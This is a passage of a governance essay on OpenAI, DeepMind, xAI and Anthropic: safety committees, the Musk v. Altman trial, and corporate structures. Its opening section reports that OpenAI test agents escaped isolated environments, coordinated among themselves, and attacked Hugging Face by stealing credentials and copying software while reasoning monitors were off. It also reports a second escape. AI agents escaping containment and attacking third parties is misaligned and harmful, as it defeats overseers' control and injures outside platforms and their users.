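The committee has used its powers at least a little. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that it had formally asked for models to be delayed twice and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Kolter also reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging, but the testimony it quotes names no models and gives no dates, so the formal delays may have come before the restructuring.

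A harder test came that summer, while OpenAI was training and testing unreleased models. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private software.

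OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack. According to the critics' chronology, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, the agents had been using an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI learned that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it about a week later.

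Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of these warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident, but the committee is not known to have used its powers before or during the attack. Its best-known power would not have helped, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee might have ordered a halt to the tests or demanded better monitoring if somebody had told it that agents were breaking out of their test environments.

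For the same reason, the incident does not prove that the directors broke the mission-only rule. That rule governs what directors consider when they make decisions, and the decisions in the chronology seem to have been made by engineers and incident responders. Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant" on this point, which seems fair. If the directors knew about the escapes and let the tests continue in order to save time or money, they broke the rule. If they didn't know, the fault is in how the company reports problems to its board, which the agreements do much less to address.

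### Two pauses in training

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would pause some training and testing because a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses this policy to decide whether a model is safe to release. It was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman acknowledged that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment." OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days later.

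The new precautions soon failed. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI paused training again in September after agents escaped a secure test environment a second time. In a November post, OpenAI said this pause lasted from September 20 to October 1.

The company announced both pauses, and the committee is not known to have ordered either one. The agreements were supposed to settle whether the committee could force a pause on unwilling executives, but neither episode tested this.

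OpenAI also broke up its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. *OpenAI Report Card* places this just before the Hugging Face incident, while OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), from mid-August, places it afterwards. Either way, the committee's part-time members lost a specialist team they could have consulted.

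The committee has no publicly known staff of its own to make up for this. As of September, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company, though it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety."

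If the committee lacks investigators, the Foundation's directors could demand some from the company. Under the memorandum, the company must give the Foundation the staff, research access and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The Foundation doesn't seem to have used this power.

### The critics' verdicts and OpenAI's reply

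Not For Private Gain reviewed the 20 main commitments in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight more, mostly because outsiders could not check. It did not declare any commitment definitely broken, but it found possible breaches of three: the mission-only rule, the duty to support the nonprofit, and the independence of the company's directors. It judged OpenAI partly compliant on teenage safety. The other three commitments were too early or too uncertain to judge.

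*OpenAI Report Card* is harsher about the directors' independence. About two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners. OpenAI still passes under a narrow definition of independence, because Altman is the only director who works for it. The broader part of the definition, about relationships that could affect judgment, ought to cover some of these cases, but the directors apply it to themselves.

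The critics and OpenAI also disagree about the company's safety policies. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document to meet new legal requirements in California and Europe. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new document applies mainly to models OpenAI has released to outsiders, and it omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the older framework "remains the foundation" of the company's approach and that the new document applies parts of it to particular laws.

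OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and publishing a narrower document for regulators does not cancel a broader one. But OpenAI can face penalties under California law for violating the new document, while the older framework is a policy it can rewrite. By September, OpenAI had not updated the older framework for 17 months, so that document still did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

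The OpenAI Foundation credits the attorneys general with strengthening its governance and presents Christiano's appointment as building on their agreements. It wants board members who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions," but OpenAI has given few details that would let outsiders judge how often they do so. The first annual report would be the natural place for those details. No report had appeared by September, and none is known to have appeared since, though a year has now passed.

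The attorneys general are best placed to find out more. California's office has opened an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. Neither inquiry has yet produced a public finding against OpenAI. California's matters more for these conditions because Bonta's office can enforce them.

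### A mission without "safely"

Charities describe their mission each year on a tax form. Gioino compared OpenAI's forms and found that it had changed the wording six times in nine years. For 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." On the 2024 form, released in November 2025, the mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."

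Much of the coverage concerned the missing word "safely." Gioino writes that it was in every earlier filing, but in the versions she reproduces it appears only for 2022 and 2023. The versions from before 2022 mentioned building or deploying "safe" AI, so the 2024 form was the first with no reference to safety. It was also the first without the phrase about financial return. Few people remarked on that second omission, although it better describes what changed at OpenAI in those years.

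Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who noticed the new wording, argued that it would be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. OpenAI says it changed the wording to serve the same goal. The short version of the mission predates 2025, and a summary on a tax form does not amend a nonprofit's legal purpose. The memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Delaware's attorney general describes that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

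The mission-only rule makes Ebrahim's worry more serious. It requires directors to consider only the mission when safety is at stake, so the mission's wording matters more than it would at most companies. An explicit reference to safety would have made it harder to argue that a risky release served humanity. The OpenAI Foundation was still using the short version of the mission statement in October 2026.

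### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026 (AP, 2026). In September, Not For Private Gain cited reports that the offering would come in 2027 or sooner. OpenAI had not listed its shares by early December. Bracy writes that it would be the first company under a charity's control to go public.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The company could not weaken Class N stock to please investors without the Foundation's consent, and the Foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that Class N stock and the committee's contract will survive a listing.

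The public could learn more from a listing than it has from the first year of the agreements. A prospectus must explain who controls a company and what risks investors face, and a charity's power to halt a product without regard to profit is plainly one of those risks. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. Bracy fears that the commission is moving in the opposite direction, with proposals to require less disclosure from the largest new listings.

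A listing on a national exchange would also make it easier for a stockholder who cares about safety to sue. Until then, suing to enforce a public benefit corporation's duties requires 2% of its shares, worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's last reported value of $852 billion. After a listing, $2 million of stock would be enough. Nobody has tested whether such a lawsuit could enforce the mission-only rule, but a charity or a wealthy former employee could afford to try.

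But the pressure on directors would grow. If the committee halted an important model, the share price would probably fall within minutes, and thousands of employees would see how much the decision had cost them. In 2023, the threat to a planned share sale may have been one reason employees turned against the board for dismissing Altman.

The Foundation's defense against other stockholders would also weaken. New shares dilute its 26% stake, and it must sell stock to make the large grants it has promised. If its stake fell to 10%, the other stockholders would need 74% of their own votes, down from 90%, to remove a director the Foundation had appointed and wanted to keep.

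## Who can enforce a founding promise in court

The attorneys general won their conditions by negotiating with OpenAI, whereas Elon Musk tried to enforce its founding promises in court. Musk co-founded OpenAI, co-chaired it and gave it about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, arguing that they had turned a charity he funded into a business, and accused Microsoft of helping them. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk lost because he had sued too late, so nobody yet knows whether the promises were binding.

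### What Musk said OpenAI had promised

Musk said he gave to OpenAI on the terms that it would be open source and remain a nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reviewed the evidence in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (reproduced by FindLaw). In 2015 the founders had written that OpenAI would not exist for anyone's private gain and would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit."

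The founders came closest to a bargain in September 2017, when they were discussing how to raise more money than donors would give. Musk told the others to either leave or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would provide no more funding until they made "a firm commitment to stay." Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman gave a similar assurance. But that November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." He also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt."

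Brockman's notes are embarrassing, but they are better evidence of what he intended than of what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI argued that the 2017 assurances came after Musk had given most of the money, so they could hardly have been the terms of his donations. Musk had also proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow." OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with him.

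Some evidence favored Musk. In 2018, after hearing of OpenAI's commercial plans, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott wrote that he couldn't imagine big donors had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back." So at least one informed outsider had taken the founding statements as more than a description of OpenAI's plans at the time.

### The legal theories

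Musk's main claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust. A donor creates one by handing over property and showing that they intend the recipient to use it for a particular charitable purpose. A gift to a hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust, but a gift for a charity's general purposes does not. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were for its general purposes. Gonzalez Rogers answered that a donor's purpose can be specific even if it matches what the charity already does, and left for trial whether Musk had set any terms.

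In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial because the existence of a trust "remains a toss-up" (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). If there was a trust, she thought the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs," according to Fortune (2025).

Musk had also claimed that he and OpenAI had an implied contract. In October 2025, the judge made him choose between that claim and unjust enrichment, a claim for the return of a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. He chose unjust enrichment. An expert witness for Musk attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times what he gave. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Brockman's notes had mattered most to those claims.

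| Claim | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, the OpenAI Foundation | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | The same three and OpenAI Group PBC | Too late |
| Aiding and abetting a breach of trust | Microsoft | Jury did not reach it |
| Fraud | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI | Musk dropped it in April 2026 |
| Implied contract | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI | Musk gave it up in October 2025 |

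Musk's lawsuit got further than the one Robert Keeler's estate brought over Dartmouth's golf course, because California law is more favorable to donors than New Hampshire law. In a 2005 case, a California court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation after UCLA failed to fill a chair in heart and chest surgery that the donor had endowed. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could likewise sue as a donor, even though his money had passed through intermediaries that legally owned it. She also rejected the argument that he could not use California's rules because OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware.

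The ruling doesn't bind other judges, but it gives large donors to California charities a better chance of having their cases heard. It helps less against AI developers, because they now get nearly all their money from investors and customers.

### A verdict about time

At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. Altman and Brockman said Musk had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and sued only after starting a competitor, xAI (Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026)). OpenAI had earlier called the lawsuit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

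OpenAI's winning defense was that Musk sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, counting from when he discovered the wrong or should have. He filed on August 5, 2024, so the trust claim was too late if he had discovered the wrong, or should have, by August 2021. For the unjust enrichment claim, the date was August 2022.

OpenAI had a good deal of evidence that he did. Altman sent him the proposed terms of the capped-profit partnership in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, though he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft."

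Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden the extent of the change. Altman had told him that the partnership's investors "should never expect a profit." There was no evidence that Altman told him that investors could take more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in the rest, or told him that OpenAI had moved nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Musk said he understood the breach only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion and, by his account, the profit caps disappeared. The deal actually kept a cap on Microsoft's profit, though a very high one.

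On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously sided with OpenAI. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* reports that they answered "yes" when asked whether the time limit barred the charitable trust claim, and "yes" again for unjust enrichment. Under the form's instructions, they skipped the remaining questions, so they answered only two of the eight (MLex, *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court*, 2026).

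So the jury did not decide whether a trust existed, whether anyone broke it or whether Microsoft helped. It also did not consider OpenAI's other defenses, that Musk's delay had unfairly harmed the defendants and that his own misconduct should bar the claims. The verdict form contains neither of the findings that some news reports described. MLex wrote that the jury had found no breach, and Daily Journal wrote that it had found for Microsoft on timing.

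The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers made the decision. She accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune (2026)). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public (2026)). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that she would also rule in writing, but there is no known account of that ruling.

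Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested he would struggle, because when he knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. As of early December, there was no known report that he had filed an appeal. This may not mean he has given up, because a federal appeal usually has to wait until the trial court has dealt with every claim, and his lawsuit had a second phase on competition and false advertising.

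Musk's companies also accuse OpenAI, in a separate case, of conspiring with Apple to monopolize the chatbot market (凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026)). That case is due for trial in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2027, but it will not revisit the founding promises.

### What the verdict leaves open

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality." William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defense, called it a substantive decision and said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts." Savitt is right that the jurors rejected Musk's account of when he learned what OpenAI was doing, but they could have done so and still believed his account of what he was promised. Musk's fear that the case would set a precedent for looting charities is exaggerated, because a jury's finding about what one donor knew does not bind other courts.

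Even a win for Musk would have done little to settle whether OpenAI's Charter is enforceable, because his claim depended on terms attached to particular gifts. OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, two months after he left the board, and by then he had given roughly three-quarters of his total donations. The Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it was made to the public, and no donor is known to have given money in exchange for it.

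The outcome shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that a company abandons gradually. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have said that the nonprofit still controlled everything and would receive whatever was left above the caps. By 2024, when he had a much stronger argument, he was too late. O'Keefe and colleagues counted on a similar time limit to protect a Windfall Clause from stockholders who objected years after the company signed it, but in the Oakland case the time limit protected the company from Musk's claim.

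Founders who want a promise to last could write down what would count as a breach, require the company to tell a named outsider about every relevant change, and agree that each later breach starts a new period for suing. OpenAI's founders didn't set out terms this way, so Musk had to piece his together from emails.

### Who else could sue

The attorneys general are in the strongest position to enforce a founding promise. Nobody disputes their standing to sue over a charity's assets, and California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case, compared with three for Musk. But both attorneys general have agreed not to oppose the 2025 restructuring, so a future case would probably have to concern something OpenAI did afterwards or failed to disclose.

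Attorneys general also have little authority over a public benefit corporation that no charity controls. When such companies were new, Reiser identified enforcement as one of their main problems in UC Davis's business law journal, and saw an opportunity for attorneys general that other scholars had mostly overlooked. Lawmakers could make attorneys general responsible for enforcement, but an official who already supervises thousands of charities might not have the staff to question an AI company's decisions.

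A charity's own directors can also sue. California's Supreme Court allowed this in 1964, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, because trustees are few and are responsible for the charity's affairs. At OpenAI, a member of the Foundation's board could therefore sue the others. Kolter and Christiano are the most likely to do so, since they don't sit on the company's board. They would know far more than Musk did about what was happening inside OpenAI, and could act sooner. But they would be suing the people they work with, and might lose their seats and their access to information.

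Stockholders who hold enough shares can sue a public benefit corporation over how its directors balance profit against the public benefit. BasisPoint Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, an opinion piece that calls the form "ethics-washing," points out that the people who can sue are mostly not the people harmed. A worker who loses a job to an AI model, or a town whose hospital is hacked with one, has no claim under the company's mission. They could sue over their own injury under other laws if they could prove the company caused it, but the court would not consider whether the company had broken its founding promise.

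Members of the public can't enforce the mission except by persuading an attorney general to do it. The *Holt* court wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation," which is a sensible worry for a charity with a small budget but less so for a foundation with $167 billion.

### What a stock market listing adds

Lévesque, who wrote a November 2026 AI Now Institute report on Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks legal structure alone won't hold these companies to their missions. In *Coming Soon*, the institute's summary of the report, Lévesque (2026) expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first. But listings also give outsiders two new ways to put pressure on the companies, through shareholder activism and the stricter accountability rules of securities law.

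Almost anybody who can afford some shares can be an activist. Activists can question directors at the annual meeting, put proposals to a vote and embarrass the company in front of its investors, but winning a vote is harder. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the voting power on general shareholder matters, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), so they could defeat a proposal that every other stockholder supported. Most stockholders also bought their shares to make money, so an activist who wants the company to delay a profitable model may not find many allies.

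Securities law is a more serious threat, because investors can sue a listed company for misleading them about something that matters to the share price. If a company told investors that a safety committee reviewed every model, and the share price collapsed when this turned out to be false, those who had bought shares because of that statement could claim their losses. The public would benefit only indirectly, if the fear of such lawsuits made the company more careful.

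However, the law punishes companies for deception, not for making weak promises. Courts usually treat a phrase such as "benefit humanity" as too vague to mislead an investor. A company can also protect itself by disclosing how weak its promises are, as Anthropic did when it described its founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable. Such disclosure informs investors but doesn't make the pledges any stronger.

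Lévesque's comparison gives another reason not to expect too much from either mechanism. Google has been a listed company since 2004, and activist shareholders and securities lawyers have watched it throughout, yet Lévesque finds that it still puts financial interest first.

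## DeepMind's bid for independence and xAI's dropped benefit status

DeepMind and xAI each made a commitment that lasted only as long as the company's owner wanted it to. DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, is a London company founded in 2010 to build AGI. It negotiated limits on Google's use of its technology before Google bought it in 2014, and its founders then spent years asking for a more independent legal form. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, took on a public purpose under Nevada law and gave it up within fourteen months.

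### The reported terms of the 2014 sale

Google paid about $600 million for DeepMind. As part of the deal, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of its AI, according to *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, published three years later. The founders reportedly also made the sale conditional on Google keeping the technology out of military use. Neither company has published the sale contract, so these terms are known only from reporting.

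The fullest account is Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, which drew on 25 sources, most of them anonymous. One person familiar with the sale said the two companies had also signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave an Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind created. Another source said all three founders, Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, sat on this board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement but said ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days."

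If that account is right, the agreement covered more than most of the devices OpenAI adopted, because it dealt with control of AGI and not just with profits or board seats. Hodson's source thought it gave DeepMind solid legal backing. But after the sale, Google was DeepMind's only shareholder, and a sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors. New directors could then agree with Google to cancel the contract. Similarly, the bet in Schelling's story of the house sale would not bind the buyer if he owned the third party he made it with. The founders could have guarded against this by giving an outsider the right to enforce the agreement, but Hodson's sources do not mention such a right.

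Little is known about what the board did, and Google never named its members. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, Musk hosted a meeting of a DeepMind safety council at SpaceX and was unimpressed by it. It isn't certain that this council was the Ethics Board in Hodson's account, and no public record shows either body making a decision that bound Google.

### A promise about hospital data

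DeepMind's health division was an early sign of how well the company would keep its promises. Suleyman set it up in 2016 to build Streams, an app that would warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. The work required confidential medical records, and Suleyman wrote that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. He also appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology.

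One panel member, Mike Bracken, asked for the powers of a non-executive director. Hodson's sources say Suleyman scoffed at the idea, though DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Bracken quit in December 2017, worried that the panel was mostly for show. Its head, Julian Huppert, disagreed, arguing that members could do more good because they had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

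Google created its own health division in November 2018, and news broke five days later that it would absorb DeepMind's. The partner hospitals had three days' notice. DeepMind said it was combining the two efforts because everyone agreed it made sense to do so "with increased resources." It denied that the move would let Google use patient data in other products, and said that no hospital's contract would pass to Google without the hospital's consent.

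Huppert's panel could have criticized the takeover but had no power to stop it. The hospitals had more leverage because each could refuse to transfer its contract to Google, though they couldn't keep the health division independent either.

### The talks that ended in 2021

DeepMind's founders wanted more than the 2014 terms gave them. Ten people familiar with Hassabis's career at Google told reporters in 2025 that he had spent several years trying to spin the unit off, or at least to have it run independently. One proposal would have given DeepMind the legal status of a nonprofit. The founders may have kept asking because they doubted that the Review Agreement's control over AGI would hold. They may also have wanted independence in matters the agreement didn't cover.

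Google rejected DeepMind's bid for independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind had recently told its staff. Google is not known to have explained its decision publicly in any detail, but it had a clear financial interest in refusing. In 2017 DeepMind lost £282 million, spending £200 million on staff and billing other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, only £54 million. A nonprofit DeepMind would have needed Google to keep paying for research it no longer controlled, or another sponsor to take over the funding.

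No outsider had to approve Google's refusal or hear about it in advance. The founders' main leverage was the threat to leave and take loyal researchers with them. Hodson thought this gave Hassabis considerable power, because Google would rather have given DeepMind's researchers more independence than lost them to Facebook or Apple. OpenAI's employees used the same kind of threat in 2023 to bring Altman back. But leaving early would also have cost DeepMind's founders money. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when they could leave with their full payment from the sale. Hassabis's share was probably worth around £100 million.

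### Who controls Google DeepMind now

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group, to form Google DeepMind. The merged unit builds Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, so it is now central to the business from which DeepMind's founders once hoped to be more independent.

Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. The question of who would control DeepMind's AGI is therefore much less remote than in 2014. Nobody has said publicly whether the Review Agreement is still in force.

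Kavukcuoglu said the unit's mission, to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, had not changed. But Lévesque classes Alphabet as a traditional for-profit corporation, so the mission is company policy. Management can rewrite it, and it gives outsiders no right to sue.

The reported limit on military use seems to have fared worst. Google's public AI principles had ruled out weapons since 2018, but the company removed that pledge in February 2025. The Pentagon later began pressing AI companies for agreements without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes spending months trying to hold DeepMind to its commitment against supporting "killer robots." He asked many senior and respected people to act, and nearly all declined. Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon, and Turner resigned.

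*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on these events, says the agreement lets the government use Google's models for essentially whatever it wants, and that Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that something like this would not happen. This serious charge can't be checked because no outsider has seen the sale contract. The condition may have expired or applied only to technology that DeepMind already had.

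Axios reports growing employee pushback at Google and the loss of several top researchers to rival labs. Company sources partly blamed low morale for a months-long delay to a new Gemini model. Axios does not attribute these problems to the weapons agreement, and they may have other causes. Jeff Dean, who had been at Google for 27 years, left with several colleagues to start a public benefit corporation called Discovery Loop. The group wanted more freedom from the financial demands of a listed company, and Dean said the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Google will invest in Discovery Loop and be its cloud provider.

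### xAI's fourteen months as a benefit corporation

X.AI Corp. filed its articles of incorporation in Nevada on March 9, 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from the state's business portal. That December, The Information reported that the company was a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose under Nevada law. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole" (The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*). This wording is close to the standard legal definition of a general public benefit and does not mention AI, whereas Anthropic's certificate commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly.

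On paper, the status required the directors to state each year whether, in their opinion, the company had failed in any material respect to pursue its public benefit (Public.Law, *NRS 78B.180*). The Decoder wrote that an outsider had to assess the company every year. The law may require less, since Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2026) refers to a "third-party standard," which could mean that the company assesses itself using someone else's criteria.

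If xAI neglected its purpose or failed to publish its report, the remedy was a lawsuit called a benefit enforcement proceeding, defined in Public.Law's *NRS 78B.030* (2021). Only a director or a large shareholder could bring one, according to *Elon Musk's xAI jumps on the bandwagon of rich startups benefiting humanity*. xAI had no known equivalent of the trust that Anthropic added to the same basic corporate form, which left enforcement to Musk's fellow directors and investors.

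xAI then dropped the status without announcing it. CNBC found the change in Nevada's records and reported in August 2025 that it had taken place by May 9, 2024. For more than fifteen months, then, anyone who relied on the earlier coverage would have believed that xAI still had a legal duty to the public. The status had lasted barely long enough for a first annual report.

Ending the benefit status was simple under Justia's *NRS 78B.120* (2019). A company deletes the sentence in its articles that makes it a benefit corporation, and the shareholders approve the deletion by a "minimum status vote," which means two-thirds in the model law that many states have followed. The section does not require a public announcement or give any official a chance to object. Both this version and the later text on FindLaw require the same vote for a merger that would end the status and for a sale of nearly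 all the company's property, so an owner can't avoid the vote by selling the company.

Nevada protects investors more when a company adopts benefit status than when it drops it. If an existing corporation adopts the status, a shareholder who objects can make it buy back their shares at market value, under Justia's *NRS 78B.110* (2019). The section on ending the status has no matching right, so someone who invested in xAI because of its public purpose, and then lost the vote, could not use that section to demand their money back.

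xAI is not known to have given a reason. It announced a $6 billion funding round later in May 2024, which makes a request from investors possible, but there is no direct evidence of one. A benefit corporation can raise billions, as Anthropic has shown, so the money alone would not explain the change.

The timing was awkward for Musk, who less than three months later filed the lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland. He testified in April 2026 that starting as a nonprofit had given OpenAI "the moral high ground" and a halo effect, and that it could not enjoy these and then switch to a for-profit model (Michigan Public's *In court, Elon Musk accuses OpenAI of trying to 'have your cake* (2026)). Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, he agreed that xAI was also a for-profit business. He said there was nothing wrong with a for-profit organization, according to CTV News' *Musk grilled on AI profits at OpenAI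 trial*. When the lawyer asked why he had never formed a nonprofit to pursue AGI, Musk said he had formed OpenAI as one (Piedmont Exedra).

Musk has a point, because xAI was for-profit from the start and did not take charitable donations. The complaint about halos still applies to xAI on a smaller scale, because it got favorable comparisons with OpenAI and Anthropic when the press learned of its benefit status, and it didn't tell the press when that status ended.

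### xAI inside SpaceX

Musk merged xAI with X, his social media company, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined business on February 2, 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and gave xAI's investors 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). The stated purpose was to build data centers in space. Nevada records then listed SpaceX as xAI's "managing member," according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (2026).

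SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) accounts for both mergers as deals between businesses under common control, so Musk was on both sides of each. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, a merger that ended that status would have needed the special vote, but a vote is a weak safeguard when the person proposing the deal controls most of the shares.

SpaceX listed its shares in June. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, and Musk holds most of them. Unlike OpenAI's Class N stock, which is supposed to protect a charitable mission, the Class B shares protect the founder. Musk had about 85% of the votes before the offering, and only the Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman (Ervine 2026, *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal*), so in effect he cannot be removed without his consent.

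SpaceX has also weakened the two kinds of pressure that Lévesque expected a stock market listing to bring. It adopted Texas's limits on shareholder proposals, which makes activism harder. Its bylaws bar class actions and require arbitration for many disputes, and a shareholder needs 3% of the stock to sue on the company's behalf. That stake would be worth $37.5 billion at the combined value in the February deal, compared with the $2 million needed at a listed public benefit corporation in Delaware. Before the offering, a group of fund overseers objected to SpaceX's terms and wrote that, to their knowledge, no major US company had gone public with such an arbitration rule (Fortune (2026)).

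xAI's goal of understanding the universe is now part of SpaceX's mission, along with making life multiplanetary. Musk's pay is the financial incentive most firmly tied to that mission. Ervine reports that Musk receives a billion restricted shares only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and a permanent colony of a million people lives on Mars. Another 300 million shares, which replaced his xAI award, depend on market value and on 100 terawatts of data centers in space. Neither award, as Ervine describes them, depends on whether xAI's models are safe.

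## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

When xAI gave up its public purpose in 2024, only its shareholders had a vote on the change. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as xAI was, but since 2023 its stockholders have included the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no equivalent at xAI. The Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, and it has the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders also gained special voting powers when the company listed its shares in November 2026, and the outcome of a dispute between them and the trustees may depend on a single board seat.

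### Why benefit status was not enough

Anthropic's 2023 explanation of the Trust starts with the pressures directors normally face. Stockholders elect them, can remove them and can sue them, and companies often pay them in stock. Becoming a public benefit corporation widens what directors may consider but leaves these pressures in place. Suppose a board delays a model for six months because it might help somebody make a biological weapon. Delaware law gives the directors good protection against a lawsuit over the lost profit, but stockholders can still vote them out, and the people the delay was meant to protect have no vote.

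Anthropic described the problem as one of externalities, which are costs or benefits to people who aren't party to a deal. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public can't, so a board that answers only to stockholders has little reason to consider effects on the public. Anthropic expected AI to create larger externalities than any earlier technology, and it did not expect the law to adapt in time.

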